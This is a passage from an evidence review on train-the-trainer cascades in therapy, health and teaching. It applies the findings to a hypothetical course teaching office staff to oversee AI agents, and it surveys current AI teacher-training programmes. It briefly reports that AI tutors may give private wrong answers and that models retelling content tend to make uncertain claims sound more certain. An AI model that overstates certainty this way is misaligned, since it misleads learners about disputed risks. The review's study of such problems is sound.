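| 7 | 2017 | 35 | 35 | 7.03 | 0.41 |

Scores fell when the Norwegians first taught the course, but they recovered in the third generation and stayed close to the original level, although the researchers had expected them to keep falling. Meanwhile, the trainees became less specialised. About half of the first generation had at least six years of university education, mostly in psychology or psychiatry, compared with 13 percent of later generations.

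### What the scores leave out

The averages cover only people who passed, so they could not have fallen below 6.0. They also seem to exclude failed recordings, since the study analysed 1,964 recordings, exactly four for each of the 491 certified therapists. Of the 502 trainees who submitted recordings, 75 had at least one that failed. Those 75 received detailed written feedback, an offer of extra coaching and up to three chances to submit again, and only 11 never passed.

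The stable averages therefore show that Norway kept its standard, which is the purpose of certification, but not that each generation learned equally well from the course. First-attempt scores would be better evidence of that. Still, most generations averaged almost a full point above the pass mark, so the minimum alone does not explain the results.

The national team led the training of every generation after the first, and its membership did not change for the first ten years. The training was therefore not handed down seven times, and a therapist who qualified in 2009 was about as far from the developers as one who qualified in 2003. In later years, regional teams and about 60 experienced therapists did much of the training and coaching. This put some trainees a step further from the developers, but the published scores do not separate them from the others. The Norwegian results are good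 evidence for a short cascade run repeatedly by the same people, but provide little evidence about a long one.

All the scores come from certification, when trainees knew they would be assessed. *Is There a Scale-up Penalty?* (Tommeraas and Ogden, 2015) reports that therapists had to submit two to eight recorded sessions a year to stay certified, but Askeland and colleagues had no scores from later practice. They also work for the Norwegian centre that runs the programme or for the developers' organisation.

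A certification score matters only if it predicts the quality of later work. *Treatment Fidelity during Therapist Initial Training is related to Subsequent Effectiveness* (Thijssen, Albrecht and colleagues, 2017) tested this in the Netherlands, where the same programme uses the same scale and pass mark. The study compared 25 therapists' certification scores with the progress of 86 families they treated afterwards. Higher scores in three of the five categories were associated with larger improvements in children's behaviour after 18 months, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. Scores were not linked to improvement on a second measure of behaviour, based on daily phone calls to parents. Because every therapist in the study had qualified, it cannot show whether people below the pass mark would have done worse.

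### Did families still benefit?

Tommeraas and Ogden compared 59 families from an early Norwegian trial of parent training with 263 from the national programme. First-generation therapists had treated most of the early families, and second- and third-generation therapists had treated most of the others. In parents' reports, the average score on a scale of problem behaviour fell by about 7 points in both groups. The reports did not show the 25 to 50 percent loss of effect that earlier cost studies had assumed expansion would cause.

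Teachers' reports are less reassuring. Their average rating of problem behaviour fell from 25.4 to 18.8 in the early group, but only from 20.3 to 19.0 in the national programme. The children in the national programme started with fewer problems, and a combined test of the teachers' ratings found no significant difference between the groups. But that test included only 48 children from the early trial, so it could have missed a real loss of effectiveness.

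About a third of the families in the national programme dropped out of the study before the second measurement, far more than in the early trial. The comparison also had no untreated group, so some of the improvement may have happened anyway. Judging by the parents' evidence, the benefits held up through the third generation, but the comparison does not cover the last four generations.

### The price

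Employers agree in writing to let trainees spend at least 40 percent of their working time on the programme. Over 18 months, that is more than seven months of full-time work for each trainee, though part of it is spent treating families, which is already their job. Newly certified therapists attend 16 days of coaching over two years and at least three days a year after that. The state pays for a national centre through a fixed budget item, and the national team now has 20 members.

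In return, Norway kept most of its trainers. Of the 491 people who qualified, 314 were still certified and practising at the time of the study, after an average of nine years. In the Scottish suicide prevention programme, only about a quarter of the trainers ever ran a session. The comparison is unfair to the Scottish programme, because Norway's therapists use the method in their regular work and do not have to find time for a separate course.

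### An in-house trainer or outside experts

Few organisations that want to teach agent oversight could spend 18 months on each trainer. A trial in 24 American college counselling centres tested a much lighter design for training therapists in interpersonal psychotherapy, a treatment for depression and eating disorders that focuses on a patient's relationships. *Training Models for Implementing Evidence-Based Psychological Treatment*, by Wilfley, Agras and colleagues, reports the main results for 184 therapists.

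The researchers randomly assigned each centre to one of two training methods. In one, experts taught the therapists in a two-day workshop and then offered a monthly phone call for up to a year. In the other, the centre's study director chose one therapist as a trainer. That person attended the same workshop, treated up to two patients while an expert gave feedback on recorded sessions, and then took a second workshop on how to teach. The new trainer spent about six months training two to nine colleagues and offered them weekly group meetings.

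Raters who did not know which method a centre had used listened to recordings of therapy sessions. They scored adherence (whether therapists did what the treatment prescribes) and competence (how skilfully they did it). Raghavan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2024) calculated the costs in *Cost-effectiveness of train-the-trainer versus expert consultation training models*.

| | In-house trainer | Outside experts |
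|---|---|---|
| Gain in adherence (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Gain in competence (scale of 0 to 2) | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Gain in knowledge | 0.64 SD | 0.69 SD |
| Cost per therapist | $3,407 | $2,055 |
| Cost per point of adherence | $14,813 | $10,816 |
| Cost per point of competence | $19,033 | $19,386 |

The in-house trainers' colleagues gained 0.47 SD more in competence, with a plausible range from almost nothing to 0.89 SD. The differences in adherence and knowledge could easily be due to chance. So adding a tier did no measurable harm here and may have helped, whereas the Ugandan literacy cascade lost much of the gain from direct training. The American trainers taught a handful of highly educated colleagues in the same building.

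The scores were low in both groups. Even therapists with an in-house trainer averaged only 0.21 out of 2 for competence after the training. The improvement looks large in standard deviations mainly because almost everyone started near zero, so a buyer who saw only the effect sizes might think these therapists had mastered the treatment.

*Maintenance of Training Effects of Two Models for Implementing Evidence-Based Psychological Treatment* reports on the same therapists an average of 19 months after training. Those with an in-house trainer now scored higher on adherence and competence, but only 23 therapists sent in recordings at that stage. The study suggests that trainers may have created a supportive culture and continued to advise colleagues after the experts' phone calls ended, which is plausible but untested. The amount of help does not seem to explain the earlier result, because therapists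 with an in-house trainer reported no more hours of consultation than the others.

Another possible reason is that the trainers practised on real patients and got feedback before they taught anyone. According to Raghavan and colleagues, experts supervised each trainer until they judged the trainer ready to teach. This was a simple form of certification, but every centre with an in-house trainer had it, so the trial cannot show what it contributed.

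An earlier trial taught motivational interviewing, a counselling method, and found no difference between training by experts and training by in-house trainers. The researchers noted that the in-house trainers covered the material less skilfully than the experts and had to fit the teaching around their existing work.

The in-house trainer costs only $353 less per point of competence than the experts, a difference of less than 2 percent, and no one gained close to a full point. The experts are better value for adherence.

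The number of learners matters more. Preparing one trainer cost $8,194, and each therapist then cost $1,821 to train, $234 less than with the experts. A centre would therefore have to train about 35 therapists to recover the cost of the trainer. Some centres also trained staff who were not in the study, and their running costs averaged $894 per therapist, which would reduce the number needed to eight. A centre won't recover the full cost if the trainer leaves before training enough therapists, and about 61 percent of college counselling centres lose at least one member of staff each year.

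### Coaching compared with a central course

The college trial combined coaching with several other things, but a South African trial comes closer to isolating the effect of coaching. In *How to Improve Teaching Practice?*, Cilliers, Fleisch and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 180 primary schools to three groups. Teachers in 50 schools attended a two-day central course twice a year. In another 50, a reading coach visited about once a month to watch a lesson, give feedback and demonstrate techniques. The remaining 80 schools carried on as usual. Both programmes used the same lesson plans and reading books and took a similar number of hours, and the coaches also taught on the central courses.

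After two years, pupils of coached teachers were 0.24 SD ahead of the comparison group in reading. Pupils whose teachers had attended the courses were 0.12 SD ahead, a difference that could be due to chance. Coaching cost more, at $43 per pupil a year against $31 for the courses, but improved reading more per dollar. The cost of the courses was largely for the venue and the teachers' travel, food and accommodation.

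The two methods did equally well in the first year. In the second, with a new set of teachers, only the coached schools continued to gain on the comparison group. That difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Classroom observations suggest that coaching helped with the hardest technique in the programme, having pupils read aloud in small groups while the teacher listened and corrected them. Coaching increased the share of teachers who could produce a list of their reading groups by 34 percentage points, while the courses increased it by 17. Neither programme changed how often the whole class read aloud together, which is easy to organise and almost all teachers already did.

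The South African coaches worked with classroom teachers, so the trial does not show how coaching affects people who train others. But running a practice exercise is also hard to learn from a lecture. Refusing an agent's proposed action is easy to describe on a slide, but it is harder to notice that a learner has approved all four actions without reading them, and to respond without just giving the answer.

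### Local teachers as trainers in Switzerland

A cascade in the Swiss canton of Vaud covers subjects closer to AI. It prepares primary school teachers to teach computer science, the use of digital tools and digital citizenship. *An adapted cascade model to scale primary school digital education curricular reforms* (El-Hamamsy, Monnier and colleagues, 2023) describes how its trainers were chosen and supported.

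The organisers recruited practising teachers from the region who were interested in the subject and in training their colleagues. The new trainers kept teaching their own classes and set aside at least a day a week for the role. They spent 26.5 days over about six months preparing, which included trying the activities themselves and watching experts run sessions. They then taught in fixed pairs, while the experts handled the logistics, prepared them for each new session and discussed it with them afterwards.

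Fourteen trainers taught about 700 teachers. In the second year, 75 percent of those teachers said they had used at least one of the activities in class. The rate was similar among 350 teachers whom the experts had taught directly in a pilot. When asked about having working teachers as trainers, 87 percent saw the trainers' link to classroom practice as an advantage.

The comparison with the pilot is rough because the pilot took place mostly before the pandemic and the organisers improved the course afterwards. The researchers also did not measure how accurately the trainers taught. Trainers said in group discussions that they sometimes cut theory or left out a tool when time was short, so some dilution probably occurred. Ten of the 15 people recruited remained when the study was written. Several trainers complained that they had no official title and earned less than other trainers for the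 same work.

They also said they felt less credible teaching activities they had never tried with their own pupils. In robotics, some knew barely more than the people they were training. Many AI trainers will be in that position, because the tools are new and change quickly.

### A procedure for an AI programme

Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole. It applies the designs above to the hypothetical office course on agent oversight.

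Trainers should already use an AI agent in their own work and want to teach. Each candidate should name the group they will train and the date of the first session, and show a manager's written agreement to the time. Organisers should tell candidates before they accept that someone will watch them teach and that they may fail. Some first-generation therapists in Norway refused to follow the quality rules or accept the coach assigned to them, so the national team became stricter about selection. Given the Swiss losses, an organiser who needs ten trainers should probably recruit about 15.

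Candidates need more than enthusiasm for AI or alarm about it. If they have rated the danger of AI from 0 to 1, the organiser can pair people whose ratings differ. Each may then notice when the other drifts from the script.

Before teaching, candidates should pass every line of the core specification as learners. They should then teach two recorded sessions to real learners, one with the wrong-list exercise and one with the four-action exercise. Norway asks trainees to show that they can handle difficulties as well as introduce a skill. The assessor can test for this by asking one learner to say, "I'd ask the agent what it's doing first", and another to ask whether AI will wipe us out.

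The assessor fills in the session checklist and fails any candidate who teaches a core line wrongly or leaves it out, however good the rest of the session was. This is stricter than the Norwegian rule, under which a high score for rapport can make up for a lower one for knowledge. The reason is that a mistake, such as telling people to report first and wait for instructions, is more convincing when it comes from a warm and well-organised trainer.

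The assessor should work in another department and not have trained the candidate. Before scoring anyone, the assessor and an expert should separately mark the same three recordings, one with a planted error, and compare results. They will probably disagree most about the line on catastrophe, so it is worth including at least one borderline answer.

A candidate who fails gets a written list of what to change and a coaching session, then records the failed part again with new learners. Until they pass, they can help a certified trainer but not teach alone. A limit of three further attempts, as in Norway, seems reasonable. The organiser should keep the results of first attempts, because they show how well the trainers' course works. If half the candidates fail on the same line, the main problem is probably the course.

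The core of the Norwegian parenting programme hardly changed in almost 20 years, so a therapist who qualified in 2003 could still be teaching the right content in 2019. AI products change more often, so an AI trainer's certificate should carry a date and lapse for any line that a product update affects. A ten-minute check on the new controls can renew it.

A small organisation can reduce most of this:

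| Part | Fuller version | Low-budget version |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Interview and signed agreement with the manager | An email from the manager giving the group, the date and the paid hours |
| Preparation | Several days over a few months, including watching experts teach | One day, then sitting in on one expert session |
| Coaching | A coach reviews a session every two weeks | A coach attends the trainer's first session |
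| Certification | Two recorded sessions | One recorded session with both exercises |
| After a fail | Written feedback, coaching and up to three further attempts | Written feedback and one further attempt |
| Later checks | A new recording from every trainer each year | A new recording from a few trainers chosen at random |

Suppose 20 candidates each submit one recording and five have to submit a second. If each of the 25 recordings takes an hour and a half to watch and mark, certification needs 37.5 hours of an assessor's time, or about one working week. An organiser who can't spare that time should train fewer people rather than drop the observed session.

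Coaching by video call would save on travel, but it may work less well. In *Is virtual coaching of teachers less effective than in-person coaching?*, Cilliers, Fleisch and colleagues suggest, again using evidence from South Africa, that teachers may benefit more from meeting their coach face to face. Agent oversight takes place on a screen, which a remote coach can see as well as anyone. But the coach should attend the first session in person, because it is easier to see from inside the room which learners are clicking "approve" without reading.

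## Holding the content constant with scripts, recordings and AI tutors

Even a certified trainer can drop or change a line by the tenth session. If every tier watches the same recorded lesson, no trainer has to teach the content from memory. The local trainer plays the lesson, leads the discussion and runs the practice. Learners at the last tier then hear the experts' own words, including the hedges that people tend to leave out when they retell something.

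A script is a cheaper way to get some of this benefit, but it leaves more to the trainer, who can skip a line or explain it badly. Scripted lessons did not prevent the large first-year loss in the Ugandan literacy cascade. The trial had no group without scripts, though, so the loss might have been larger without them.

### The tablet course in Pakistan

The Thinking Healthy Programme is a talking therapy for women with depression during pregnancy or after birth. Community health workers can deliver it on home visits once trained, but Pakistan has few specialists to train them. *Using technology to scale-up training and supervision of community health workers* (Rahman, Akhtar and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of a recorded course in Swat, a northern district recovering from armed conflict and floods. The researchers randomly assigned 80 health workers to two ways of learning the therapy.

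Psychologists taught 40 of the workers directly for five days and then met them every month. The other 40 were two tiers further from the specialists. A specialist trained a psychology graduate, who took the health workers' usual supervisors through a 20-hour course on a tablet. The supervisors then took these workers through the same course. Animated characters explained the therapy and acted out visits to mothers, with on-screen prompts for the group to comment or solve a problem. The supervisors, who had no background in mental health, mainly helped people use the app, got them talking and organised role-plays. They also held monthly supervision meetings, and the graduate in turn supervised them over Skype.

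Assessors scored each worker on 16 skills, each from 1 to 3, without knowing how the worker had trained. Totals could range from 16 to 48, and 38 counted as competent.

| | Tablet cascade | Specialist teaching | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after training | 24.97 | 27.27 | −2.30 (−4.87 to 0.27) |
| Score at three months | 44.48 | 43.63 | 0.85 (−1.88 to 3.59) |
| Cost per worker | $117 | $170 | −$53 |

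This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the usual one. The researchers decide in advance how large a loss to accept, in this case five points. They then calculate a 95 percent interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. If the whole interval is above −5, the new method passes.

Straight after training, the tablet cascade passed by only 0.13 of a point, so slightly lower scores in the tablet group would have reversed the result. The researchers had also set a generous margin, which allowed for a loss of almost 0.9 standard deviations (one SD was about 5.8 points). The measured shortfall was 0.4 SD, which could be due to chance but would matter if it were real.

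The three-month result is well inside the margin, but 10 of the 40 workers in each group had dropped out by then. Of the 30 who remained in each group, 27 of those taught through the tablet cascade and 28 of those taught by specialists were competent. If every missing worker had failed, the rates would still have been close, at 67.5 and 70 percent. The comparison would be misleading only if the workers who left one group were much better than those who left the other.

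Scores rose by more than 16 points in both groups. Learning does not explain all of the rise, because assessors scored role-plays the first time and real home visits the second. Rahman and colleagues did not measure whether the mothers recovered.

The trial had no group trained through a cascade without the tablet, so it cannot show how much the recording helped. An earlier cascade for the same therapy used no recording. In Atif, Nisar and colleagues (2019), *Scaling-up psychological interventions in resource-poor settings*, local trainers taught 45 volunteers in person, and 43 of the volunteers reached a satisfactory standard. However, each of those trainers had first spent six months treating at least two mothers under supervision, whereas the supervisors in Swat had a five-day course. The main advantage of a recording may be that trainers need much less preparation.

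### Later versions of the course

*Standardising Training of Nurses in an Evidence-Based Psychosocial Intervention for Perinatal Depression* (Nisar, Yin and colleagues, 2022) reports a Chinese trial that repeated the comparison with 100 nursing students, whose regular tutor ran the tablet course. The difference was −1.35 points, in favour of specialist teaching, and its interval (−3.17 to 0.46) was well within the same five-point margin.

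These students did not go on to treat patients, and the share who met the standard fell from 84 percent to about half in the tablet group and from 89 to 45 percent in the specialist group. The pass mark was 43, compared with 38 in Pakistan, so the two trials' pass rates are not comparable. But the decline within the Chinese trial suggests that recorded lessons are no better than live ones at preventing forgetting.

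The Pakistani team then put the therapy itself on the tablet. Local women with no healthcare experience, called peers, visited depressed mothers and played them animated stories about problems like their own. *Technology-assisted cognitive-behavioral therapy for perinatal depression delivered by lived-experience peers* (Rahman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) compared this with the standard therapy, delivered by health workers whom specialists had trained and supervised. The trial covered 980 women in 70 villages. Three months after the birth, 92.3 percent of the women visited by peers no longer had depression, compared with 83.5 percent of the others. By six months the gap was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

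Here the recording reached the person at the end of the chain. But the trial changed both who visited the mothers and what they brought. The peers may have had more time or motivation than the health workers, who had many other duties, so the results may not be due to the app.

The app cost $147,793 to design. In the trial, delivering the therapy cost $69 a woman with the app and $59 without it, mainly because each peer visited only about six women. The researchers estimate that if every worker had a full caseload, these costs would fall to $24 with the app and $44 without it. The app would then save $20 a woman and cover its design cost after about 7,400 women. A small organisation would do better to use a phone to film an expert than to commission animated characters.

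Atif, Nazir and colleagues (2026) followed the 50 peers for a year in *Technology-assisted platform (TAP) for training and supervision of task-shared psychosocial interventions*. An animated specialist taught the peers, and on-screen instructions showed the local trainer when to stop for a discussion or a role-play. The day after the course, at most 15 percent of the peers were proficient in general helping skills such as showing empathy. A year later, at least 70 percent were. The study had no comparison group, and the assessors may have been lenient because they knew they were marking lay people. A year of practice and monthly supervision may also explain much of the gain.

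One trainer said getting used to the device took up half of the initial training. Another wanted more time to discuss the harder ideas. Some peers left the programme. Those the researchers interviewed had left mainly because their personal circumstances had changed, and they described the training much as the others did.

The earlier cascade without tablets had to replace volunteers 21 times in three years. Nine left for personal reasons, five moved away, six scored too low and one was not acceptable to the families. A better lesson would have kept few of these volunteers, but a recording should make their replacements easier to train, because they do not have to wait for a specialist's next visit.

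### Videos still need practice

In Malawi, lay health workers offer HIV tests to the partners and children of people with the virus. *Digital Training for Lay Health Care Workers' Knowledge and Skills* (Tembo, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested an addition to the workers' usual two-hour live course. Workers at a randomly chosen third of the sites also watched eight hours of video, including acted counselling sessions. They then practised in small groups for nearly 14 hours, received feedback by phone and met monthly to review their site's results.

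Their knowledge scores improved by 4.4 points more than those of workers who took only the usual course. The difference was much larger when the workers counselled actors playing clients. On a 15-step checklist, they scored 30.5 percentage points higher when the actor played a person with HIV and 24 points higher when the actor played a partner or relative.

The trial does not show that videos are better than live teaching, because the workers who had them also received more than 20 extra hours of training. It also cannot separate the effect of the videos from the effect of the practice. Still, few studies measure skill. *Outcomes of Digital Training for Community Health Workers* (Tembo, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies from poorer countries, and most of the evidence concerns knowledge or whether workers liked the training. Fifteen of the studies did not assign people at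 random, and only one reported clinical results.

### Sending the course straight to learners

If people can learn from a recording, an organisation could send it straight to the final learners. This would remove the losses between tiers and the problem of trainers who never train. An expert could correct a mistake once, and everyone who opened the course afterwards would see the correction.

A trial in rural India is good evidence that recorded lessons can save money. It randomly assigned 339 health workers to learn a treatment for depression in a classroom, from recorded lessons on a phone, or from the same lessons with remote coaching. Miller, in *Bringing Depression Treatment to Texas With Lessons Learned in India*, puts the cost at $209 a person in the classroom, $150 with recordings and coaching, and $121 with recordings alone. Knowledge improved in all three groups. The group with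 recordings alone gained slightly less, but the difference could be due to chance. Between 87 and 96 percent of each group finished, according to the Mental Health for All Lab's *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of digital approaches for training frontline health workers* (2026).

However, many people do not finish online courses. Mathur, Weiss and colleagues (2023), in *Developing knowledge-based psychotherapeutic competencies in non-specialist providers*, enrolled 277 Indian students and charity workers in a recorded course on helping teenagers solve problems. Of those who studied alone, 40.3 percent completed it, compared with 69.6 percent of those who were also offered up to four weekly phone calls from a coach. The coached group's knowledge also improved by 0.33 standard deviations more. The health workers in the other trial were learning a treatment they could use in their jobs,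 which may be why more of them finished.

The calls lasted about 25 minutes each. The coaches were lay counsellors who had taken the training themselves, and they answered questions and helped people plan their time. In effect, Mathur and colleagues put a tier back but gave it an easier job than teaching the course. Both Indian trials measured knowledge and did not observe anyone treating a patient, so they give little support for teaching entirely online when the subject is a skill, such as stopping an agent.

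Direct courses also miss people who lack a device or don't know how to use one. Atif and colleagues cite figures showing that 81 percent of men in Pakistan own a mobile phone, but only 52 percent of women. The tablet therapy worked offline, and the mothers did not need to own or operate a device. A local trainer with one tablet can reach people whom an online course would miss. Even in an office, cleaners or drivers may have no work computer, although an AI agent may handle their schedules and personal data.

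### AI tutors and assistants for trainers

Unlike a recording, an AI tutor can answer questions and invent new examples. It can also play a colleague who asks whether AI will wipe us out, so that learners can practise replying as often as they want. This could let an organisation remove a tier of training or support a weak trainer, but there is still little evidence on using AI tutors to train teachers.

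Lim's *A Landscape Review of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Teacher Professional Development at Scale*, from October 2026, screened 504 articles and found 34 that directly addressed its questions. It describes chatbots, AI-assisted evaluation reports and automation as "tentatively effective". AI also helped programmes reach teachers who lived far away or taught less common subjects. But Lim says a main limitation is how little research exists. The National Institute of Teaching's *Artificial intelligence enabled professional learning* rates the evidence as weak and the effects on teachers as mixed, and much of the research it covers predates today's language models.

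Recent studies, which Stanford SCALE's *Teaching* summarises, give a similarly mixed picture:

- In Peru, a World Bank study gave teachers AI licences, training and follow-up support. Their use of AI rose sharply, but they saved no time on any of their core tasks.
- In a pilot with a simulated AI classroom, trainee physics teachers raised their average score on written cases from 13.9 to 16.7 out of 18. Most of the gain came from asking better questions.
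- AI ratings of classroom teaching usually came within one scale point of human ratings. In another study, however, ratings varied considerably when AI models assessed teaching repeatedly, and no model was highly reliable on every aspect.
- Online tutors considered automated feedback less accurate and less fair than feedback from learners, but they acted on both about equally.

None of these studies used an AI tutor to replace a tier of trainers. The results on ratings support using AI to pick out recordings for an assessor to watch, but not to decide who gets a certificate.

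AI tutors also make errors harder to find. An expert can check a recording once, but a tutor writes something new for every learner. If 10,000 learners each asked five questions and the tutor got 1 percent of them wrong, it would give 500 false answers in private conversations that no trainer sees. The error rate is invented, and a good model given the course manual may do much better. But in the experiments on retelling, models often made an uncertain claim sound more certain, which would distort the line on catastrophe without producing an obvious mistake.

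A designer can reduce the risk by having the tutor answer from the manual and refer any question the manual doesn't cover to a named person. Before launch, an expert should ask the tutor a few dozen real questions from learners, each several times in different words, and mark the answers. The expert should repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model.

### When the developer's product teaches its own risks

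A company that sells an AI agent has a conflict of interest if its own tutor teaches people what can go wrong with that agent. The company knows the product better than anyone and can update a lesson on the day a setting changes, but it has a commercial reason to play down ordinary faults and present its safeguards as sufficient. The incentive could work either way for catastrophic risks, since a warning that AI may become extremely powerful can also make the product sound impressive.

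The company may profit from the course even if the content is accurate. The Peruvian study found that licences and training greatly increased AI use. An employer that accepts a free safety course may therefore find that its staff use the product more, whether or not they supervise it better.

This doesn't prove that any particular tutor is biased, but an employer can check. Someone outside the company should write the core content and the final test. They can then put the same questions to tutors from two developers, remove the tutors' names from the answers and have an assessor mark them against the core. The questions should cover incidents involving each developer's products. The assessor should mark against the evidence rather than only compare the answers, because both tutors could give the same wrong answer.

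### Choosing a method for each kind of content

The table below applies this evidence to the four kinds of content in an AI risk course. Its choices are judgements, because none of the trials above taught AI risk.

| Content | Recording | Script | AI tutor | Live trainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable facts | First choice | Good substitute where there is no equipment | Useful for quizzes and new examples | Takes questions |
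| Disputed claims | First choice, with experts on each side speaking for themselves | Gives the trainer the exact core sentence to read out | Only after an expert has tested its answers | Listens to how learners put the claim in their own words |
| Dated facts | Poor, because it soon goes out of date | First choice, as a one-page sheet with a date and a named owner | Useful if it answers from the current sheet | Checks the sheet against the product before the session |
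| Skills | Shows what good performance looks like | Sets out the exercise and the pass standard | Offers extra practice between sessions | First choice, to watch and correct |

In the hypothetical office course, a ten-minute video could explain why telling an agent not to do something doesn't prevent it from doing it, and show someone stopping an agent that is emailing the wrong list. The trainer would then hand out the dated settings sheet and spend the next 40 minutes on the wrong-list and four-action exercises. The video should not show where the stop button is unless the organiser is willing to refilm that part after every redesign.

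Two experts who disagree about the risk of an AI catastrophe could each record a two-minute statement. A worried or sceptical trainer could not then change what the experts said, but could still favour one side afterwards with a remark like "Of course, the first one is right". A visiting assessor should therefore spend little time checking the video and most of the visit listening to the discussion that follows.

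## How AI training cascades are run today and what they measure

Several countries teach AI through cascades, mostly by training schoolteachers. Their organisers publish how many people they have trained and often how confident those people feel, but much less about what anyone learned. As of December 2026, no organiser of an AI cascade seems to have published how accurately the final learners understood the content.

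### Rwanda's national programme

In July 2025, researchers from MIT RAISE, an AI education initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its offshoot Day of AI trained 150 Rwandan master teachers. The four-day course drew teachers from every district, according to Day of AI's *Groundbreaking AI Teacher Training Program in Rwanda*. The master teachers then went home to train others. MIT RAISE reports that the programme had reached more than 5,000 teachers by the end of December.

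That is about 33 teachers for each master teacher in under six months, a much faster start than the English health programme's. The total does not show how many master teachers taught. If only a quarter did, as in the Scottish suicide prevention programme, each would have trained about 130 people, which is high but possible.

MIT RAISE wants teachers and pupils to engage with AI critically and ethically as well as use it. Its announcement includes no test results for the master teachers or anyone they taught, so people outside the programme cannot tell whether the master teachers passed on the critical approach to AI.

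In 2026, Day of AI announced training for another 15,000 teachers over the summer, ahead of a new AI curriculum for all of Rwanda's more than four million pupils. If the original 150 remained the only master teachers, each would have about 27,000 pupils downstream, not far below the figure for India's national census trainers.

When Day of AI reports an outcome, it is usually confidence. In a Brazilian pilot, the share of teachers who felt confident in their AI literacy rose from 41 to 92 percent. Teachers rated the training 4.8 out of 5, but neither figure measures what they learned.

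A programme in the Philippines is expanding much more slowly. UP NISMED, a science and mathematics education institute at the University of the Philippines, first trained trainers in a curriculum developed with MIT. It then ran three-day courses for 29 teachers in October 2025 and 21 in December. The teachers prepared datasets, tried an activity on neural networks and wrote plans for using the curriculum in their schools. UP NISMED reports attendance and activities but no test scores. With only 50 teachers, however, it could visit every classroom, which would be difficult for Rwanda's organisers.

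### Experience AI

Experience AI publishes more about its results than the other cascades do. The Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British computing education charity, developed it with Google DeepMind, mainly for pupils aged 11 to 14. According to the foundation's *Experience AI Global impact report* (2026), by February 2026 it had trained more than 300 people from partner organisations, who had in turn trained over 30,000 educators in 38 countries, about 100 each. A later post, *Supporting AI education for 150,000 learners in Aotearoa New Zealand and Australia*, raises the total number of educators trained to more than 50,000.

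The foundation says those 50,000 educators "can reach" an estimated 4.8 million young people. This is an estimate of how many pupils they could teach. The number who had a lesson may be much lower, since many trainers in other subjects never taught.

Local partners run the courses, so the length and group size vary. In *Igniting innovation*, Murithi describes a two-day workshop in Kenya that was planned for 40 teachers but drew more than 100. The turnout shows that teachers want the training, but unless the organisers found more than twice as many trainers, each teacher got less help with the practical work.

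The foundation surveyed people at two tiers. Of 16,955 educators, 93 percent agreed that the training had increased their knowledge of AI concepts. Of 23,985 pupils, 87 percent agreed that they knew more about the benefits and risks of AI. Few cascades in any subject survey so many final learners, but these are self-ratings, not test results. One Polish pupil wrote, "I now know what the risks of using AI are (I didn't before)", but this doesn't show whether the risks the pupil learned about are real.

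A success story in the same report shows how hard it is to judge accuracy without listening to lessons. John Pierce, a primary school teacher in Kenya, says he now teaches pupils that "AI is not here to replace humans" but to work in collaboration with them. Saying that AI won't replace humans is a reassuring forecast on a question that experts dispute. Talk of collaboration also makes AI sound like a colleague, although the course's designers try to avoid language that gives AI human traits or intentions. Pierce may have been simplifying for an interviewer, and his trainer may never have said either thing, but an assessor with a checklist would still want to find out where both claims came from.

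Partner representatives observed some lessons and found that pupils were engaged and could give examples of what they had learned. The foundation was also testing a way to collect assessment data from pupils. If it publishes the results, Experience AI could become the first AI cascade with a measure of accuracy at its last tier.

For now, partners mostly measure confidence and reach. Team4Tech's *Experience AI* (2026) describes a course that prepared leaders of non-profits to teach the material. All of them reported that their confidence had improved substantially. Team4Tech planned to ask them within six months how many teachers and students they had trained, which should at least identify those who never started.

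### Teacher training in the United States

The American Federation of Teachers, a union, plans to train more teachers than any programme above has reached so far. According to OpenAI, one of its partners, the union's National Academy for AI Instruction aims to train 400,000 educators in five years, about one in ten American teachers. Klein (2025) reports in *Microsoft, OpenAI Partner With AFT to Train Teachers on AI* that AI companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI pledged $23 million. With no other money, the academy could spend about $58 on each educator, half what the tablet cascade in Pakistan cost per health worker.

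The academy held its first training session in New York in March 2026. Randi Weingarten, the union's president, told Education Week (2026) that teachers want to be "in the driver's seat for AI as opposed to the companies". *In the AI Revolution, Who Gets to Lead the Nation's Classrooms?* (Buyinza, 2026) describes the training as teacher-led, with practical guardrails and a focus on safe and ethical use. If teachers who take the course later lead it, the academy will be a cascade too. The academy also has a conflict of interest, because AI companies are paying for its lessons on how to judge their products.

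More American teachers now get some AI training, but usually not much. Heubeck (2026), in *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?*, reports that in national surveys the share of teachers with no training fell from almost 60 percent in October 2024 to 50 percent a year later and 42 percent last winter. In the latest survey, 22 percent had attended several sessions and 9 percent had ongoing training. The remaining 27 percent or so had presumably attended only one session.

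Access also depends on where a teacher works. In 2024, 67 percent of low-poverty districts offered AI training, a far higher share than of high-poverty districts, according to RAND Corporation research cited by K-12 Dive. Some teachers may not want the training. In an early 2026 survey of 651 teachers, 13 percent were not at all eager to learn more about using AI in their teaching, and another 24 percent were only slightly eager.

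A programme can train thousands of teachers without a cascade. Colleague AI's *Call for NSF Grant Participants* (2026) describes one, funded by the National Science Foundation, that is training at least 4,800 American educators. The organisers' own trainers, who are researchers and experienced teachers, run sessions of half a day to two days in person or by video. Educators can also work through the material alone. Direct training is still manageable at that size, but the union's target is more than 80 times larger.

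### Tools and risk

Many of these courses spend more time on using AI than on what can go wrong with it. Heubeck describes a Connecticut high school that started by using AI to plan lessons, schedule and write emails to parents, then found it harder to use AI in teaching itself. A teacher-training specialist told Heubeck that schools "can't stop with efficiencies", but recommended better teaching with AI as the next step, not supervising it.

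*AI Professional Development Workshop for Secondary School Teachers* (Chan, Cheng and Choi, 2026) gives the clearest breakdown of course time. It describes a 14-hour course at MIT's Hong Kong Innovation Node in which participants built phone apps with AI features. The timetable set aside half an hour, less than 4 percent of the course, for "critical issues" in AI education. Risk also came up at other times, because the teaching method ends each project with a discussion that includes the project's ethical implications.

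Experience AI gives more attention to risk. Its lessons cover how AI systems work, what they are used for, and their social and ethical effects. The organisers in Rwanda have similar aims.

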